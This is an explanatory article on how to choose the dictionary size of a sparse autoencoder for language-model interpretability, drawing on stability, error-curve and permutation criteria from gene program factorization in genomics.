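# How to choose the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, with lessons from gene program factorization

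## What is being counted when a dictionary size or a number of gene programs is chosen?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few items from a learned list, in the hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge or an error in code. The list is the dictionary, its items are features, and the number of features is the dictionary size. Whoever builds the SAE chooses this number before training, and the choice changes which features the SAE learns.

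Genomics has a similar problem. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells often want to summarize the measurements as a short list of gene expression programs, which are sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Their usual methods also require choosing the number of programs in advance, and they have spent about two decades developing criteria for that choice. Whether those criteria apply to SAEs depends on what the number of programs and the dictionary size each represent.

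### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768, and in large models it is many thousands. SAE researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Each number in such a vector, called a neuron, would be easy to interpret if, say, it rose at the word "blue" and stayed near zero otherwise, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation has been superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions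 by giving each concept a direction in the d-dimensional space instead of its own axis. Only d directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons.

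If the concepts lie along directions, the SAE is used to find them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Some researchers have since returned to neurons, particularly those in a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one open model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron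 contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, so an analyst who uses them doesn't have to choose a number, as anyone who trains an SAE must.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Take one activation x. The encoder computes a strength for each of the F features in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), for i = 1 to F

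Here wᵢ is a learned vector, cᵢ a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a code of F non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each feature has its own decoder vector vᵢ, which is its direction in activation space, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts all these quantities to lower a loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as the average over activations of

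‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖vᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and total feature strength. The penalty includes the decoder vector's length ‖vᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of features active on one input, small. They canneasily penalise it directly, because it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead, which also lowers the strengths of features that are clearly present. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest strengths on each input and setting the rest to zero, so k fixes L0 directly. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common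 range for k. Neither the penalty nor k determines F, so an SAE with k = 32 can have a thousand features or a million.

The standard measure of fit is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over many inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction; an SAE that returned the average every time would score 0.

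Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. However, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves the largest with about 12 million features in use. F is therefore the maximum number of features an SAE can use, and the number it does use after training can be much lower.

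### Gene expression programs

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in each cell. These counts form a matrix X with one row per cell and one column per gene. A row usually mixes the expression of several gene programs, and the sequencer records only their sum. For example, a dividing liver cell expresses both the genes that make it a liver cell and the genes for division. *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* (Kotliar, Veres and colleagues, 2019) separates identity programs, like the first set, from activity programs, like the second.

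Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) tries to undo the mixing. It looks for two smaller matrices, neither with any negative entry, such that

X ≈ UG

The analyst chooses the rank of the factorization, K, which is the number of programs. The matrix G has K rows, one per program, and each row gives the weight of every gene in that program. The matrix U has one row per cell and K columns, and its entries, called usages, measure how much each cell expresses each program.

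An invented example with three cells, four genes and K = 2 shows the whole thing:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cell 1 (3 × program 1) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cell 2 (2 × program 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Cell 3 (program 1 + program 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The analyst must infer the programs from the three cell rows alone. With K = 1, the best single program leaves 36% of the summed squares of the data unexplained. With K = 2, the fit is exact, and there is only one solution apart from order and scale, because each program has a gene that the other lacks. With K = 3, many solutions fit exactly. For example, program 2 can split into one program for gene B alone and another for gene C alone, or cell 3 can have its own program, with weights 2, 2, 3 and 1. All of these solutions have zero error, so the error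 can't be used to choose among them. The error does have an elbow at K = 2, the point where adding programs stops reducing it. With real data, extra programs can keep reducing the error by fitting noise, so the elbow is seldom this sharp.

In practice, K is small relative to the size of the matrix. Kotliar and colleagues described 52,600 cells from human brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, using 2,000 genes and 31 programs. They interpreted 28 of these as identity programs and 3 as activity programs. U and G together contain about 1.7 million numbers, compared with 105 million in the original matrix. Older studies measured whole tissue samples and had far fewer rows. In the review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Devarajan (2008) works through an example with 38 bone marrow samples from leukaemia patients and 5,000 genes, where K = 2 is enough to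 separate the two main forms of the disease. Devarajan also gives the usual upper limit on K. With n samples and p genes, K should satisfy (n + p)K < np, so that the factors contain fewer numbers than the data.

NMF starts from random values and stops at a local optimum, so repeated runs give different results. Kotliar and colleagues therefore built consensus NMF, which pools many runs. They also found no simple rule that suits every dataset for choosing K, the number of gene programs.

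### Where the two problems match and where they part

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and gene program factorization both describe an observation as a sum of learned parts with non-negative strengths, and in both a person chooses the number of parts. This number is called K in genomics and corresponds to F, the dictionary size of an SAE. K is easily confused with the k of a TopK SAE, which is a different quantity.

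| | Gene programs (NMF) | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | a cell or tissue sample | the activation at one token |
| Its coordinates | genes | the d entries of the activation |
| Learned part | program, a row of G | feature, with decoder vector vᵢ |
| Strength of a part | usage | feature activation fᵢ(x) |
| Number of parts | K, usually in the tens; 31 in the organoids of Kotliar and colleagues | F, thousands to millions; up to 34 million in Templeton and colleagues |
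| Number of parts against coordinates | K below the number of genes | F usually above d |
| Signs within a part | zero or positive | positive or negative |
| Limit on active parts | none explicit | sparsity penalty or TopK |
| Source of the strengths | a fresh optimisation for each cell | one pass through a trained encoder |

The difference in size is the largest on paper, and it changes what reconstruction error means. A dictionary of 2d features, with one pointing up and one pointing down along each neuron's axis, can reconstruct every activation perfectly using non-negative strengths, but the analyst learns nothing beyond the neurons themselves. Only the limit on L0 rules this dictionary out, because it needs about d active features per token. NMF is constrained mainly by its small number of programs, but an SAE has too many features for their number to constrain it in the same way, so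 its reconstruction error means little unless its L0 is also known.

The explicit limit also makes SAEs favour programs that combine others, which plain NMF does not do. Suppose the SAE penalty, strength times length, applies to the earlier three cells with K = 3. Building cell 3 from programs 1 and 2 gives a penalty of √6 + √10, about 5.6. Building it from a program of its own gives √18, about 4.2. Plain NMF scores the two equally, but the penalty favours the separate program, which merely combines the other two. The arithmetic is a toy, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in SAEs. In its illustration, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one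 for each combination, and needs only one. Extra room in an SAE may therefore go to combinations of things that the smaller dictionary already contained. Nothing in NMF rewards such combinations, so applying a criterion from NMF to an SAE may lead us to mistake them for discoveries.

Signs affect what a part can represent, but they matter less for the choice of size. NMF programs can only add, so NMF cannot directly represent a program that switches genes off. An SAE's decoder vectors can have negative entries, so they can partly cancel one another. In this respect an SAE most closely resembles Semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative entries in the parts but keeps the strengths non-negative.

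Once NMF has its programs, it finds the best usages they allow by solving a least-squares problem for each cell. An SAE instead uses an encoder to quickly predict how strongly each feature should fire, because solving a new problem for every activation would be too slow at the scale of a language model. A feature can therefore have a sensible direction and still fail to fire where it should. Comparing two SAEs by their decoder vectors, as one would compare two sets of gene programs, misses these failures because it ignores the encoder.

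### A true number, or a resolution?

Both choices raise the older question of whether the data contain a definite number of parts. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues put the optimistic view in a form that one could in principle test. In this view, activations arise as x = D\*z\* + ε, where D\* is a fixed dictionary of true features, z\* is a sparse set of strengths and ε is noise. An SAE succeeds if it recovers D\* and z\* up to the order and scale of the features. If so, the right F is the number of columns in D\*. Classical theory guarantees recovery when the true features overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

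Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). They conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce such a set, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. On their view, choosing a dictionary size is more like choosing a level of detail than counting the units that exist in the model.

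Both situations occur in gene program factorization. Kotliar and colleagues simulated cells from 13 identity programs and one activity program, so the right K was 14. In real tissue, there is no known number of programs to check K against. In 10,939 cells from the pancreatic islets of four donors, they found 16 programs. One program covered two cell types that earlier work had distinguished, while many other cell types had several programs each, which tracked the donor the cells came from. The same K was too coarse for some cells and, for anyone interested in cell types, too fine for others. The microscope comparison may therefore be inexact, since a microscope magnifies the whole slide equally.

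If a true dictionary exists and training can find it, SAEs of the right size should learn nearly the same features from different random starts, and the reconstruction error should level off once the dictionary is complete. If dictionary size only sets a level of resolution, neither has to happen at any size, and an elbow in the error curve or a peak in agreement between runs may reflect the method or the amount of data as much as the network.

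## How do genomic researchers use stability to choose the number of programs?

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can return different programs when run from different random starts. Genomic researchers use this variation to test K, the number of programs. They reason that if K suits the data, most runs should produce similar programs. If it doesn't, there may be several equally good ways to divide the data, and different runs will settle on different ones. The test doesn't require knowing the right programs beforehand.

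To use stability, researchers need a measure of agreement between runs. Some compare how the runs group the samples, and others compare the programs themselves.

### Comparing how runs group the samples

In *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) looked for subtypes of cancer. They ran NMF on tumour samples and grouped the samples by the program each expressed most strongly, so K programs gave K groups.

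Two runs may find the same groups but number them differently. Brunet and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only which samples belong together. For each run, they fill in a connectivity matrix with a row and a column for every sample. An entry is 1 if the two samples share a group and 0 if they don't. The average of these matrices is the consensus matrix. Its entry for two samples, c, is the share of runs that grouped them together. If the runs all agree, every entry is 0 or 1. In Brunet and colleagues' data, 20 to 100 runs were usually enough for the matrix to settle.

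They summarize the matrix in a single number, the cophenetic correlation coefficient. To compute it, they treat 1 − c as the distance between two samples and build a tree by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest samples or groups until all the samples are connected. The distance between two groups is the average distance between a sample in one and a sample in the other. The cophenetic distance between two samples is the height at which they first join the same branch. The coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the original and cophenetic distances across all pairs of samples. It equals 1 when the consensus matrix contains only 0s and 1s, and it is usually lower when the entries lie in between. Brunet and colleagues compute it for a range of K and select values at which it begins to fall.

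They tried this on the 38 leukaemia samples that Devarajan's review also uses. With K = 2, NMF put 25 lymphoblastic leukaemias in one group, and 11 myeloid and 2 lymphoblastic leukaemias in the other. With K = 3, it also separated most of the B-cell lymphoblastic samples from the T-cell ones. With K = 4, it split the B-cell samples again, for no clear biological reason. With K = 5, the runs agreed much less.

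The rule does not clearly select one K here. Gaujoux and Seoighe (2010) repeated the analysis in *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* and found that the coefficient was 1 at K = 2, lower at 3 and 4, and much lower at 5. Devarajan, using 200 runs for each K, found a sharp fall straight after 2. Choosing the K before the first fall therefore gives 2, while choosing the K before the large fall in Gaujoux and Seoighe's curve gives 4. According to Gaujoux and Seoighe, Brunet and colleagues chose 3 because its groups matched the known types of leukaemia, so they used medical knowledge to choose among the few values that the curve suggested.

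The curve can also have more than one peak. Brunet and colleagues analysed 34 medulloblastomas, a childhood brain tumour. Of these, 25 were classic and 9 were desmoplastic, a type that looks different under the microscope. The runs agreed well at K = 2, 3 and 5 but poorly at 4 and 6. At K = 5, seven of the nine desmoplastic tumours fell into one group. Brunet and colleagues chose 5, the largest K before the coefficient dropped steeply and did not recover. Stopping at the first drop would have given K = 3 and missed that group.

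Researchers still use the coefficient, for example to judge the stability of patterns in *Bulk RNA sequencing dataset of embryonic dorsal telencephalon and cerebral cortex*, a set of measurements from mouse brains.

### Disagreement that the coefficient misses

A high cophenetic coefficient doesn't always mean that the runs agree. An alternative, the dispersion coefficient, is the average of 4(c − ½)² over all entries of the consensus matrix. An entry of 0 or 1 contributes 1 to this average, and an entry of ½, where the runs split evenly, contributes 0. An invented example with four samples, A, B, C and D, shows how the two coefficients differ:

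| Groups found | Samples that share a group | Cophenetic coefficient | Dispersion coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run: AB / CD | A and B always; C and D always | 1 | 1 |
| Half the runs: AB / C / D; the other half: A / B / CD | A and B half the time; C and D half the time | 1 | 0.75 |
| Half the runs: AB / CD; the other half: AC / BD | A and B, C and D, A and C, B and D, each half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

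In the middle row, K = 3, and each run keeps one pair together and splits the other. The distance is ½ between A and B and between C and D, and 1 between all other samples. The tree joins each pair at height ½ and the two pairs to each other at height 1. These heights match the distances exactly, so the correlation is 1, even though each pair stays together in only half the runs. The dispersion coefficient is only 12/16, or 0.75, because four of the 16 entries in the matrix are ½ and the other 12 are 0 or 1.

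In the bottom row, the runs also produce different groupings, but no tree can reproduce the distances, and the cophenetic coefficient falls to 0.5. The coefficient therefore measures whether the consensus matrix fits a tree, which is a weaker condition than agreement between runs. In this example, the coefficient is as high for K = 3 as for K = 2, although the third group comes from splitting one of the two pairs at random.

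The dispersion coefficient can be high even when the runs have nothing in common, if K is large. Suppose that every run sorts a large number of samples into K equal groups at random. Any two samples then share a group in about 1/K of the runs, and the coefficient is roughly (1 − 2/K)², which is 0 for K = 2, 0.64 for K = 10 and 0.96 for K = 100. With thousands of groups it would be close to 1, so a high value alone would be poor evidence that a dictionary of SAE size is stable.

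One remedy is to compute the coefficient on data with no combinations to find, for comparison. Gandolfi and Tramontano (2017), in *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome*, did this for chemical marks on DNA's packaging proteins and related signals, which affect which genes are active. They measured 13 marks along 833,738 short stretches of the genome in human embryonic stem cells, and used NMF to find marks that tend to occur together. For each K from 3 to 13, they computed the cophenetic coefficient from 30 runs. They then shuffled each mark's values among the stretches, which destroys any combinations but keeps the same set of values for each mark, and recomputed the coefficient. They repeated this 20 times to see how much the coefficient varied.

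On the real data, the coefficient first peaked at K = 4 and then fell quickly, so the original rule, taken literally, would have selected 4. Gandolfi and Tramontano instead looked for the smallest K from which the real coefficient stayed more than four standard deviations above the shuffled average, and this gave 7. From there, the real coefficient rose to a plateau of 0.99, while the shuffled one fell to its lowest value at K = 11. Values above 7 therefore also passed the test, and they chose 7 because it was the smallest. Preferring the smallest value is reasonable when large values of K are known to be unhelpful. Gandolfi and Tramontano note that at large K many programs contain a single mark, which is no use for finding combinations.

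### Comparing the programs themselves

Sorting samples by their strongest program also discards a lot of information. Frigyesi and Höglund (2008), in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, object that K programs need not produce K groups. For example, two programs can produce four groups if some samples express only the first program, some only the second, some both, and some neither. Frigyesi and Höglund therefore argue that the cophenetic coefficient tests whether K programs can sort the samples into K groups, rather than whether K is the right number of programs. Similarly, the method must assign the dividing liver cell to only one of its two programs. The problem would be much worse for an SAE, because dozens of features are active on a typical token and the strongest reveals little about the rest.

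Researchers interested in the programs themselves can match them directly across runs. Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013) developed a way to do this for mutations in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*. Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and faulty DNA repair each tend to cause a characteristic mix of mutations, called a mutational signature, and a cancer genome contains the sum of several signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues count 96 types of mutation in each genome and use NMF to separate the signatures. The number of signatures corresponds to K.

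Before each run, they redraw every genome's mutations at random, using that genome's observed proportions and keeping its total the same. This is a form of bootstrapping, a standard way to imitate the variation a fresh sample would bring. They usually repeat the redrawing and factorization 400 to 500 times, then sort the signatures from all runs into K clusters. The final signatures are the averages of these clusters.

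They measure stability by how tight and well separated the clusters are, using the silhouette score. For one signature, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the silhouette is 0.8. The average silhouette over all signatures is 1 when every run returns the same signatures, and it approaches 0 as the clusters overlap more. Alexandrov and colleagues choose a K that gives a high average silhouette and a low reconstruction error.

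They tested the procedure on 100 simulated genomes with ten known signatures. The signatures were reproducible across runs for every K from 2 to 10, so stability alone would not have identified 10 as the right number. But the error fell substantially only up to K = 10, which distinguished 10 from the smaller values. At K = 10, the average silhouette was above 0.96 and the signatures were nearly identical to the true ones.

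On real data, the number of stable signatures depended heavily on the amount of data. An earlier analysis of 21 breast cancer genomes had reported five signatures, but the new procedure found four, with most of the missing one absorbed into a similar signature. Alexandrov and colleagues found two when they used only the protein-coding 1% of the genome from 100 breast cancers, which left about 25 times fewer mutations in all. In their simulations, 100 genomes were enough to recover 15 signatures, but recovering 20 took at least 200. A stable K therefore partly reflects what the data can resolve, and a larger dataset from the same tissue may support a larger K.

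The procedure is now routine. For example, *FGFR4-associated APOBEC3 mutagenesis characterizes HER2-enriched subtype of human breast cancer* describes 500 runs for each number of signatures from 1 to 10 and requires an average silhouette of at least 0.80.

### Consensus NMF

Kotliar and colleagues adapted the procedure to gene expression programs in single cells. Their method, consensus NMF (cNMF), starts from the 2,000 genes whose expression varies most between cells, beyond what their average level would lead one to expect. They scale each gene to the same variance and then proceed as follows:

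1. Run NMF R times with the same K and different random seeds.
2. Scale every program to length 1. Doubling a program's weights and halving its usages leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so without this step two equivalent programs could look different.
3. Put the programs from all the runs in one list, which contains R × K programs.
4. Remove outliers. For each program, find the L nearest programs in the list, where L = ρR, and compute the average Euclidean distance to them. Keep the program only if this average is below a threshold τ.
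5. Sort the remaining programs into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.
6. Take the median weight of each gene within each cluster. This gives K consensus programs.
7. Keep the consensus programs fixed and find the non-negative usages that best fit each cell. Then keep the usages fixed and refit the programs in standard units, this time for all genes.

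The parameter ρ is roughly the share of runs that must find a program for cNMF to keep it. Kotliar and colleagues set it to 0.3, so with 200 runs a program needs 60 close neighbours. Asked by a reviewer to justify this value, they replied that they had first used 0.35 for the simulations and that changing it to 0.3 made no difference. They set τ separately for each dataset by plotting the average distances and cutting off the long tail, which gave values from 0.03 to 0.10. These thresholds are strict, because two vectors of length 1 that lie 0.10 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

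According to Kotliar and colleagues, the filter mostly removes noise or programs that merge or split true ones. However, it only measures how often a program turns up, so it is also likely to remove a real program that is hard to find and appears in a fifth of the runs.

To choose K, Kotliar and colleagues plot the silhouette score and the reconstruction error of the consensus programs against K and look for a reasonable compromise. Alexandrov and colleagues use a similar plot, but Kotliar and colleagues measure a narrower kind of stability, because they change only the random seed and don't redraw the data. Agreement between seeds shows that the starting point doesn't matter much, but it gives less assurance that a new set of cells would yield the same program, because runs on the same data can agree on a program that fits a peculiarity of that dataset.

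### Why the most stable K can be wrong

Kotliar and colleagues tested cNMF on their simulated cells, which were built from 13 identity programs and one activity program, so the right K was 14. Each simulation had 15,000 cells. In four of the 13 cell types, 30% of the cells also expressed the activity program, which made up between 10% and 70% of their expression. In addition, 6% of the "cells" were two cells that the simulated experiment had recorded as one.

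They ran NMF and two other factorization methods 200 times each on the same data. The solutions varied considerably, especially for NMF and latent Dirichlet allocation, a method first developed to find topics in text. Many runs split one true program into several or merged several into one. A wrong K produces the same two errors, but here they occurred at a fixed K because the runs had stopped at poor local optima.

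Pooling the runs helped. When 5% of the genes assigned to the activity program were wrong, cNMF found 61% of the program's true genes. Consensus independent component analysis, which also pools runs but uses another factorization method, found 57%. Grouping the cells by their true labels, which are unknown in real data, found 56%.

Pooling did not settle the choice of K. Kotliar and colleagues advise against automatically taking the most stable K because it can often miss true biological signal, and they report that it would have been the wrong choice in their own simulation. The simulation had 14 true programs, but a reviewer who saw the plot thought 13 looked more appropriate. A factorization with 13 programs must miss at least one of the true programs or combine it with another.

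The leukaemia samples suggest why too small a K can be so stable. At K = 2, every run produced the same two groups, although one of them combined B-cell and T-cell leukaemias, which are different diseases. When K is smaller than the number of true programs, every run may merge the same two programs if they resemble each other more than they resemble any of the others. Stability can reveal a poor choice of K when several solutions fit the data equally well, because the runs then produce different results, but not when every run merges the same programs.

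Kotliar and colleagues therefore used the plot as a starting point. They examined several values of K near the most stable one and chose among them by whether the programs made biological sense. They also checked how much variance successive principal components explained, which is an error-based criterion. When the reviewers asked for an automatic rule, the team replied that the best K may be biologically ill-defined, because cell types form a hierarchy. For example, immune cells include T cells, which include helper T cells, which have subtypes of their own. An analyst could reasonably stop at any level. The team suggested going as far down the hierarchy as possible before noise dominates the data.

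The researchers could not prove that their K was right, so they checked how much the choice mattered by rerunning the analysis with every K up to four above or below it. The number of programs rose or fell by about one with each step in K. The original programs reappeared at the larger values, with correlations above 0.7. A small error in K would therefore add or remove only a program or two.

This is reassuring for someone deciding between 29 and 31 programs, but it covers a narrow range. A change of four programs is about 13% of the 31 found in the brain organoids. The SAE dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet differ in size by factors of four or more, and the check on cNMF does not show that programs would persist through a change that large.

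cNMF is also less reliable when some programs are rare or K is large. In most of Kotliar and colleagues' simulations, all cell types were equally common, but in some the rarest of 15 types made up 0.6% of the cells. cNMF missed two of the 15 identity programs in that case, and it recovered them all only when the types differed more strongly from each other. Kotliar and colleagues also advise against using cNMF when K would be larger than 31, because the large differences between cell types in such varied data obscure the subtle differences within them. They recommend grouping similar cells first and factorizing each group separately. An SAE for a large language model has far more than 31 features, and many of them are rare.

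### Ranking components by stability

Other researchers use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. ICA allows negative weights, which NMF does not, but both methods start from random values and require the researcher to choose the number of components. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out that changing this number can change every component in either method, whereas in principal component analysis the first ten components stay the same however many more one computes.

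Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, studied how stability changes with the number of components in 37 cancer datasets totaling 13,027 samples. For each number from 2 to 100, they ran ICA 100 times, clustered the components, and scored each component's stability by how compact its cluster was. They then ranked the components from most to least stable.

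As the number of components grew, their average stability fell, but the average for the ten most stable hardly changed. Large decompositions still had the stable components but added many unstable ones, which lowered the overall average. An average over all components, such as the one in a plot of silhouette scores, doesn't show that the stable ones remain.

Kairov and colleagues look for the point where unstable components start to accumulate. They plot stability against rank for every decomposition, fit one line to the steep part of the curves and another to the flat, unstable part, and call the rank where the lines cross the Maximally Stable Transcriptome Dimension (MSTD). The MSTD is the largest number of components they can use before a large share are very unstable. The name is a little misleading, because this number does not have the highest average stability. For METABRIC, a large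 breast cancer dataset, the MSTD was 29.

They then looked in METABRIC for biological signals that earlier studies had found in other cancers. Each signal behaved differently as the number of components grew:

| Signal | What happened as the number of components grew |
|---|---|
| Cell division | Hard to detect well below the MSTD; once found, still clear and separate at 100 |
| Connective-tissue cells (myofibroblasts) | Clear above 7; less stable above 45 |
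| Immune system | Clear from 4; from 30, spread over several components for more specific immune signals |
| Inflammation | Reliably detected only above 38 |

An analyst who used 29 components would therefore have had no reliable component for inflammation. Kairov and colleagues conclude that computing far too few components does more harm than computing too many, because the important signals survive in large decompositions. They also found that components ranked within the MSTD were more likely to reappear in independent datasets than those ranked below it. The total is therefore less important, since an analyst can compute more components than the MSTD suggests and give priority to the stable ones. However, a stability ranking does not show whether a low-ranked component is noise or a weak real signal.

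In *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021) had a better way to check their results. They used four bacterial datasets of 108 to 815 samples each. Experiments have shown which genes many bacterial regulators control, so McConn and colleagues could compare their components with these known sets of genes, called regulons.

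They decomposed each dataset at many different sizes, kept only the components that persisted across runs, and linked similar components at neighbouring sizes to form a tree. At small sizes, several related regulons often shared a component. In *E. coli*, for example, the genes controlled by the regulators XylR and CsqR shared a component at first and separated at larger sizes. Once a component had appeared, it usually remained as the size increased. At large enough sizes, however, most new components consisted of little more than a single gene. In the largest dataset, this was true of nearly all the components that first appeared above a size of 500.

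These single-gene components recurred across runs and passed the stability filter, so a criterion based on stability alone would have accepted them. McConn and colleagues regard them as a sign of over-decomposition, since a component with one gene gives no information about which genes work together.

Their own method, OptICA, therefore checks what the components contain as well as whether they are stable. At each size, it keeps the components that recur across runs, then counts how many match a component in the largest decomposition and how many are not dominated by a single gene. It selects the size at which the two counts are equal. *Pan-Genome Analysis of Transcriptional Regulation in Six Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Strains*, which applied OptICA, defined a match as a correlation above 0.7. *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function*, another application,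 classified a component as single-gene if its largest weight was more than twice the next largest.

McConn and colleagues compared OptICA with the MSTD and with a rule that sets the number of components by the variance that principal components explain. The MSTD calculation failed to converge on two of the four datasets, and on the other two it gave a number at which adding components still revealed more known regulons. The variance rule gave too few components for *Bacillus subtilis*, where it found about half of the regulons that ICA could recover. It gave too many for the largest *E. coli* dataset, where 51 of the 179 components were single-gene. OptICA more consistently avoided choosing too few or too many components, and it doesn't require knowing the regulons in advance. *The iModulon framework*, a review of this approach to bacterial gene regulation, presents OptICA as the way to set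 the number of components.

The single-gene test would not transfer directly to SAEs. The counterpart of a gene is one entry of the activation vector, and a feature that lies along one entry is not necessarily a failure, particularly if individual neurons are as interpretable as recent work suggests. The extra features in an oversized SAE may instead be combinations of existing ones, such as "blue square". If those combinations lower the training loss, different seeds may well find the same ones, which would then pass a stability test just as the single-gene components did.

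## How do they use error, held-out data and noise models to choose the number?

Genomic researchers also judge K, the number of programs, by how well the programs reconstruct the data. They can't just pick the K with the lowest error, because the lowest achievable error never rises as K grows. Adding a program to the best K-program solution and setting its usage to zero in every cell gives the same error with K + 1 programs. In practice, the extra program usually lowers the error by fitting noise. Once there are as many programs as genes, each program can consist of a single gene, and the reconstruction is perfect. An individual NMF run can still have a higher error at a larger K if it stops at a poor local optimum.

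### Elbows and knees

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing K when the error begins to fall more slowly. Hutchins and colleagues, who used NMF to find patterns in DNA sequences, plotted the residual sum of squares (the total of the squared reconstruction errors) against K. Gaujoux and Seoighe report that Hutchins's group chose the K at the curve's inflection point. Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. A curve that only flattens has none, so in practice analysts look for an elbow.

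The scree plot applies the same idea to principal component analysis. It shows the variance that each component explains, from largest to smallest, and the analyst looks for the last big drop. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, warn that scree plots can be quite unreliable. Even when the true variance is the same in every direction, the plot slopes downwards, because the variances in a finite sample differ by chance and the plot sorts them.

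Other researchers have tried to find the elbow without relying on judgement. *Decision of the Optimal Rank of a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Model* (Guven, 2023) uses the unit invariant knee method, which roughly means drawing a straight line between the two ends of the error curve and picking the point on the curve farthest from the line. The method is called unit invariant because rescaling either axis doesn't change the answer. It found the correct number, 10, in the simulated cancer genomes of Alexandrov and colleagues. On the 38 leukaemia samples, however, it chose 15 programs when Guven used all 5,000 genes and values of K from 3 to 37, but 3 programs when Guven used 200 genes and values of K from 2 to 6.

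Guven changed both the genes and the range of K, so the two results don't show which change mattered. But changing the range alone can change the chosen K. Suppose the error is exactly 1/K, a smooth curve with no elbow. If the analyst tries every K from 1 to 25, the point farthest from the line is at K = 5. If the analyst tries every K from 1 to 100, it is at K = 10. For this curve, the point lies at the geometric mean of the smallest and largest K. The method therefore picks a K even when there is no elbow, and the analyst's choice of range determines which one. This is a concern for SAEs because researchers have fitted similar power laws to SAE error curves.

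Sometimes the error hardly depends on K. In *A new gene-scoring method for uncovering novel glaucoma-related genes*, Huang, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) factorized gene expression in the eyes of 75 mouse strains. Explained variance was above 0.90 at every K they tried and kept rising as K increased, and they chose K = 2 using stability measures.

### Comparison with permuted data

An elbow rule doesn't specify how much the error must fall to justify a larger K. Frigyesi and Höglund, in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, set this threshold by comparison with shuffled data. They shuffle the values among the genes separately for each sample, which removes any gene programs, and run NMF on the result. Any fall in error on the shuffled data comes from fitting noise, so they raise K only while doing so reduces the error more on the real data than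 on the shuffled data.

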